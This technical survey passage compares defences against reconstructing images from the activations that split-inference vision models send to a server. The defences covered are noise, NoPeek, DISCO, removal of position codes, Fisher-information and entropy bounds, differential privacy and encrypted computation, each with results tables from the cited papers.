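Random noise hides small differences between activations, and an attacker can't subtract it because it changes every time. In *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured how much this noise lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-18 that labels CIFAR-10 photographs. They added enough noise to force at least a chosen mean squared error per pixel on any unbiased attack (one that is right on average). At both levels in the table, such an attack would do worse than returning the average photograph. The last two columns give the classifier's accuracy, which was 92.7% without noise.

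| Split | Minimum error | Noise alone | Noise with adapted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 10.7% | 74.4% |
| Early | 100 | 10.1% | 58.0% |
| Middle | 10 | 22.1% | 91.4% |
| Middle | 100 | 12.9% | 84.3% |
| Late | 10 | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Late | 100 | 33.5% | 87.6% |

With ten classes, 10% accuracy is no better than chance. For the last column, Maeng and colleagues also added noise during training, reduced the number of activation channels and trained the network to produce activations that stand out from the noise. At the lower noise level, the accuracy loss fell to 0.4 percentage points at the late split and 1.4 at the middle one. It was still 18 points at the early split, because early activations contain more information about the pixels, which takes more noise to hide.

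### NoPeek and DISCO

*NoPeek* (2020) adds a penalty to the classifier's training loss. The penalty is the distance correlation between images and activations, which measures whether images that are far apart also have activations that are far apart. For a batch of images, let a_ij be the distance between images i and j, and b_ij the distance between their activations. Subtracting the averages of row i and column j from each distance and adding back the overall average gives the centred distances A_ij and B_ij. Then

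dCor² = Σ A_ij B_ij / √(Σ A_ij² · Σ B_ij²)

If a layer only doubles every pixel, each b_ij is twice a_ij and the distance correlation is 1. If the two sets of distances are unrelated, positive and negative products largely cancel and the distance correlation is close to 0. In one experiment, the penalty lowered it from 0.6 to 0.22, with a much smaller drop in accuracy. Maeng and colleagues object that distance correlation has no proven connection to any concrete definition of privacy; a layer could scramble the distances between images and still keep every detail.

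Singh and colleagues proposed DISCO in the same 2021 paper as the attack with a deep image prior. It sets some channels to zero before the device sends the activations. An auxiliary network chooses these channels separately for each image. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct images from the remaining channels, and the auxiliary network learns to remove the channels that help the decoder most. A second loss term keeps the classifier accurate.

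Lei and colleagues added each defence to CLIP and DINOv2 and ran DRAG, their diffusion search, on the activations of layer 12. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and the LPIPS of the reconstructions. In the DISCO rows, the first LPIPS figure is for the ordinary attack and the second for one adapted to DISCO.

| Defence | CLIP, accuracy | CLIP, LPIPS | DINOv2, accuracy | DINOv2, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
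| None | 79.9% | 0.186 | 83.8% | 0.144 |
| DISCO, 10% of channels | 79.2% | 0.479 / 0.249 | 83.5% | 0.160 / 0.122 |
| DISCO, 20% of channels | 79.0% | 0.526 / 0.235 | 83.5% | 0.160 / 0.133 |
| DISCO, 50% of channels | 78.0% | 0.745 / 0.378 | 82.9% | 0.288 / 0.147 |
| NoPeek, weight 1 | 79.3% | 0.293 | 83.4% | 0.222 |
| NoPeek, weight 3 | 78.7% | 0.337 | 83.4% | 0.279 |
| NoPeek, weight 5 | 77.9% | 0.384 | 83.2% | 0.298 |

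Both defences reduce accuracy by at most two points. On CLIP, the strongest DISCO setting seems to defeat DRAG completely, because DRAG searches for an image that reproduces the zeros as if they came from the original image. But the removed channels are easy to spot by their small values. When Lei and colleagues left such channels out of the comparison, the attack's LPIPS improved from 0.745 to 0.378. On DINOv2, the adapted attack did about as well against the strongest DISCO setting as against no defence.

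NoPeek worked somewhat better on DINOv2, but the reconstructions remained close to the originals, with a DINO similarity score of 0.91 at the strongest setting.

Some of the apparent protection may not come from the defences. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the defended networks on ImageNet but attacked the undefended ones in their original form, and fine-tuning for classification may itself discard detail. The unadapted DINOv2 results for DISCO at 10% and 20% are also identical for all four attacks they tested, which suggests a copying error.

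### Attackers who retrain

Testing a defence with a decoder trained on the original activations can't show whether the defence removed information or only changed its form. For example, if a device reversed the sign of every activation before sending it, that decoder would return nonsense and the defence would appear excellent. But the activations would still contain the same information, and a decoder trained on the reversed activations would work as well as the old one did on the originals.

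Retraining is also realistic, because an attacker who can submit images to a defended device receives defended activations and can train on those pairs without knowing what the defence does. Keeping the defence secret doesn't help for long against such an attacker. Maeng and colleagues point to earlier schemes for encoding private data, including InstaHide and NeuraCrypt, that seemed safe until Carlini and colleagues broke them.

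Ren and colleagues tested several attacks on ResNet-50's first stage against two defences. One combined NoPeek with random noise, and the other was DISCO. The table gives the percentage of reconstructions with the correct label.

| Attack | No defence | Noise and NoPeek | DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 61.0% | 26.9% | 35.9% |
| Self-guided deep image prior | 65.2% | 53.3% | 43.7% |
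| FIA-Flow without its generative step | 64.3% | 38.3% | 37.4% |
| FIA-Flow | 71.3% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

Noise with NoPeek more than halves the leak when the attack is the deep image prior, but removes only nine points when the attack is FIA-Flow, which learns from recorded pairs. The PSNR results are similar, falling from 30.0 decibels to 27.7 under noise with NoPeek and 26.8 under DISCO. The comparison leaves out the defended classifiers' own accuracy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they lose for even this limited protection.

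Perera and colleagues do report that drawback, and they trained every attack on the altered activations. They tested DISCO and heavy JPEG compression on ConvNeXt. Engineers use JPEG compression to save bandwidth, not to protect privacy. It describes each small block of a grid as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the amount of each, which mostly deletes the fine patterns. The results are for Perera and colleagues' own flow method.

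| Activations | Classifier's accuracy | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | FID | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.4% | 20.78 | 0.171 | 4.19 | 65.9% |
| DISCO, 40% of channels | 84.4% | 18.68 | 0.227 | 5.61 | 60.2% |
| JPEG, quality 3 | 85.6% | 16.78 | 0.353 | 10.28 | 37.7% |

JPEG protected the images far better than DISCO and reduced accuracy less than half as much. This is probably because JPEG removes fine spatial detail everywhere, which a classifier hardly needs, whereas DISCO leaves 60% of the channels untouched and neighbouring channels often contain similar information. Even after JPEG, the reconstructions have an FID of about 10, so they still look realistic and a viewer might not notice how much of the picture the generator had invented.

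Two defences from 2026 may not hold against an attacker who trains on the defended activations. *DecoyFace* (2026) protects face recognition by adding decoy cues to the activations, so that a reconstruction shows a different person. An attacker with pairs of defended activations and true faces could learn to ignore the decoy, if the true identity can still be recovered from what the device sends. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) uses a latent diffusion model to obscure the activations that hospitals exchange while training a shared network on medical images. The paper tests this defence against a separate attacker trained on the defended activations, but only on those from the first round of training. An attacker who collected activations over many rounds might recover more.

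### Removing the position codes

SARA, an attack by Leggio and colleagues, uses traces of position in a vision transformer's shuffled tokens to put them back in order. Their defence against it removes the position codes that the network normally adds to the tokens at the start. The device also shuffles the tokens, because their order would otherwise reveal their positions.

Removing the codes without retraining would damage the classifier, so Leggio and colleagues retrain the device's blocks by distillation. The training loss is the difference between the predicted probabilities of the original network and those of the altered one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). They retrain one block at a time and leave the server's half unchanged, so one server can still work with many devices.

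They then retrained all parts of SARA on the defended network. Each cell gives the reconstructions' SSIM, then the classifier's accuracy. The adversarial version also trains the device's blocks to mislead a network that predicts token positions.

| Split after block | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16, adversarial | MAE-B/16 | MAE-B/16, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.370 / 78.3% | 0.290 / 71.9% | 0.384 / 62.6% | 0.355 / 63.7% |
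| 4 | 0.385 / 80.9% | 0.280 / 72.2% | 0.419 / 66.6% | 0.373 / 67.4% |
| 6 | 0.378 / 81.4% | 0.282 / 70.5% | 0.498 / 70.7% | 0.390 / 70.1% |
| 8 | 0.355 / 81.3% | 0.211 / 68.4% | 0.501 / 72.0% | 0.377 / 71.0% |

On ViT-B/16, this is a large improvement over shuffling alone, which left SARA's reconstructions about as good as those from unshuffled tokens. MAE-B/16 leaks more at deeper splits, probably because it learned in training how patches fit together. The adversarial version corrects this with almost no loss of accuracy on MAE-B/16, but on ViT-B/16 it lowers accuracy by a further 6 to 13 points. Its training was also unstable at the tenth block.

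With the basic defence, MAE-B/16 reaches 62.6% accuracy when split at the second block and 72.0% at the eighth. The undefended network is the same at every split, so the defence lowers accuracy by 9.4 points more at the second block than at the eighth. With an early split, only a few blocks are available to make up for the missing codes. Leggio and colleagues describe the accuracy loss as small, which is too favourable for early splits.

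Combining the defence with token removal kept SSIM below 0.4 at every split on both networks. It also made removing many tokens unnecessary. At the second block of ViT-B/16, the best setting for random dropping fell from 70 tokens per block to 5.

Without position codes, an attacker can still try to work out where the tokens belong from their content. Sky usually belongs at the top, and an edge that leaves one patch has to continue in the next. SARA's position predictor processes all the tokens together and can learn such clues, but its decoder is an ordinary network trained with squared error. A diffusion or flow model trained on the same tokens might recover more.

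### Limits that hold for every attack

Some defences come with a mathematical lower limit on the attacker's error. Maeng and colleagues derived one by adding the attacker's image prior to the Fisher information limit, which otherwise holds only for unbiased attacks. For an image x with d pixel values and any reconstruction x̂,

E[‖x̂ − x‖²] / d ≥ 1 / (F + J)

F is the average Fisher information the activations carry about each pixel value. For noise of standard deviation σ, F is the sum of the squared sensitivities of all activations to all pixel values, averaged over images and divided by σ²d. J measures how much the attacker knows from the distribution of images alone.

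For a single pixel x and the activation 2x with noise of standard deviation 0.1, F is 400. If the attacker has no prior, the minimum typical error is therefore 0.05, as before. If the attacker knows that x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05, J is also 1/0.05² = 400, and the minimum falls to √(1/800), or about 0.035.

The formula assumes that the attacker knows the network and the true distribution of images. Even a perfect generator contains no more than that, so a better generator cannot break a correctly calculated limit. But the true distribution of photographs is unknown, so J has to be estimated. If the estimate understates what the attacker knows, the limit will be too high. Maeng and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, where an attack beat the calculated limit. The limit held when they added strong noise to the photographs themselves, which makes J easier to estimate,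 but failed when the noise was very weak.

The limit depends on the assumed distribution of images too. An attacker who knows that a camera films one kitchen has a much narrower range of images to choose from, so a limit calculated for photographs in general no longer applies. The limit is also an average over images, so individual pictures can leak more, and it applies only to squared pixel error.

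Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, derived a stricter limit. The older formula averages the information over all pixels before inverting it, so a few well-preserved details make the whole image look easy to recover. The new one treats each direction in which an image can vary separately:

E[‖x̂ − x‖²] / d ≥ (1/d) · Tr((I + S)⁻¹)

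I and S are matrices of the information from the activations and the prior, respectively, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Suppose an image has two pixels, the activations contribute 400 for the first and nothing for the second, and the prior contributes 4 for each. The older limit is 2/408, or about 0.005. The new limit is ½(1/404 + 1/4), or about 0.126, because it accounts for the second pixel remaining unknown.

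Hwang and colleagues also cover networks that add no noise, for which the older limit is always zero. Their limit for these networks counts only the directions that have no effect on the activations for any image. If these directions vary from image to image, the limit can still be zero. In practice, Hwang and colleagues also count directions that have little effect. With a generous cut-off for these, attacks achieve a lower error than the limit, so the calculated value depends on a judgement about where to set the cut-off. A further version limits LPIPS instead of pixel error, although it is often loose. All the image tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10.

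For these limits, a strong generator helps the defender. Hwang and colleagues estimated S with a public diffusion model. Their estimate violated a basic mathematical requirement less often and less severely than an estimate from the older type of model that Maeng and colleagues used.

No defence can fully protect handwritten digits, because the activations must reveal which of ten digits the image shows for the classifier to work. The label is only 3.3 bits of information, but the average of all sevens looks much like any particular seven. An attacker who knows the label can return that average, so if a paper reports high accuracy and reconstructions worse than the average, its attack was probably weak. The average cat photograph, by contrast, reveals little about a particular cat.

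### Maximising the remaining uncertainty

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, start from the conditional entropy H(x|z), the uncertainty about the image x that remains once the attacker has seen the activations z. They proved that the smallest achievable mean squared error ξ satisfies

ξ ≥ exp(2H(x|z)/d) / (2πe)

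For a single pixel whose remaining uncertainty follows a normal distribution with variance v, the right-hand side is exactly v.

Calculating H(x|z) for a real network is impractical, so Xia and colleagues add normally distributed noise and describe the activations as a set of clusters, ideally one per class. If cluster i contains a share πᵢ of the activations and has covariance Σᵢ, and the noise has covariance Σₚ, then

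H(x|z) ≥ H(x) − Σᵢ πᵢ [−log πᵢ + ½ log(|Σᵢ + Σₚ| / |Σₚ|)]

The vertical bars stand for determinants. In one dimension, a cluster with variance 0.03 and noise with variance 0.01 give a last term of ½ log 4, or 0.69. Shrinking the cluster's variance to 0.01 lowers the term to 0.35. Training therefore pulls the activations within each cluster together until the noise hides most of their differences. The classifier stays accurate as long as the clusters remain far apart. Adding the method to existing defences improved their resistance to inversion by 12.9% to 48.2% on average, and Xia and colleagues report no loss of accuracy.

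This theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the network and the distribution of images, so a better generator does not invalidate it. Its weak point is that the guaranteed error depends on H(x), the entropy of images before the attacker sees anything. Training can ignore H(x) because it is constant, but nobody can calculate the guaranteed error without knowing its value. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, which could make H(x) so low that the guaranteed error is close to zero.

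### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes no assumption about the attacker's prior. Applied to the activations of a single image, it requires that for any two images x and x′ and any set A of possible outputs,

P(output in A | x) ≤ e^ε · P(output in A | x′)

When ε is small, the output is almost equally likely whichever image the device processed. This guarantee holds whatever generator the attacker uses, but it also hides the label from the server, because x and x′ may belong to different classes.

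The definition limits accuracy. With K equally common classes, a classifier that works from such outputs can be right at most e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1) of the time. For 1,000 classes and ε = 1, that is 0.27%. An accuracy of 80% needs an ε of at least 8.3, which allows an output to be about 4,000 times as likely for one image as for another. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Carlini and colleagues that encodings of individual images can't be both strongly indistinguishable and useful.

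Metric differential privacy is a weaker version of differential privacy that only requires similar images to be hard to tell apart. The amount of noise needed depends on how much the network can magnify a small difference between two images, and calculating that magnification exactly is intractable for deep networks. It is also unclear what a distance between images means for privacy, particularly when the distance is measured inside a network.

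### Encrypted computation

Encryption can keep the server from seeing any usable activations, and without them an image prior doesn't help an attacker. With homomorphic encryption, the server calculates on encrypted numbers and returns a result that only the device can decrypt. With secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold a share of the numbers that reveals nothing on its own, and they calculate the result together. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, which hides both the user's image and the model's weights.

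The obstacle to using these methods is the extra computation and data traffic, which Leggio and colleagues still described as substantial in 2026. Xia and colleagues also doubt that the methods scale to large datasets. The overhead is a particular problem for split inference, which is meant to save computation and bandwidth.

Secure hardware is an alternative with less computing overhead. It provides a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the server's operator cannot look into. Running an entire network there is slow, so a system called SecureInfer runs only the sensitive operations inside it and the rest on ordinary graphics processors. According to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), SecureInfer processes data at 3.7 times the rate of running everything inside.

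*PrivDNN* (2026) reduces the overhead of encryption by encrypting only some of a network's neurons. In one test, the attacker received all the outputs of the second layer, each multiplied by a random value, and tried to undo the scaling using the training images. Neither of two trained reconstruction methods recovered a meaningful picture. However, if all of an image's activations are multiplied by the same random value, their length changes but their direction does not. Such scaling would not hinder DRAG's attack on transformers, which compares only directions.
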